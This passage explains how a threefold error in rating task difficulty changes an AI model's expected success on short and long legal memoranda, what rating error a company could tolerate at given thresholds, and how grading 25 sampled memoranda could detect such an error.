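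The same mistake changes the model's chance of success by fewer percentage points when the task is very short. If the memorandum took ten minutes, a threefold error would lower that chance from 98% to 94%. But the failure rate would rise from 2% to 6%, which could be serious if nobody notices the failures.

A company can also calculate how large a rating error it could accept when deciding whether to use the model. If it requires at least a 50% chance of success, the four-hour memorandum can be up to twice as hard as its rating. If it requires 90%, the four-hour memorandum fails even if its rating is correct, while the ten-minute one could be about five times as hard as its rating and still pass.

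When experts can grade the work, a fairly small sample is enough to detect a threefold error. If lawyers graded 25 randomly chosen four-hour memoranda, the company would expect about 17 sound ones at a success rate of 67% and 10 at a rate of 40%. If it accepted the higher rate when 14 or more were sound, it would be right about nine times in ten, whichever rate was true.
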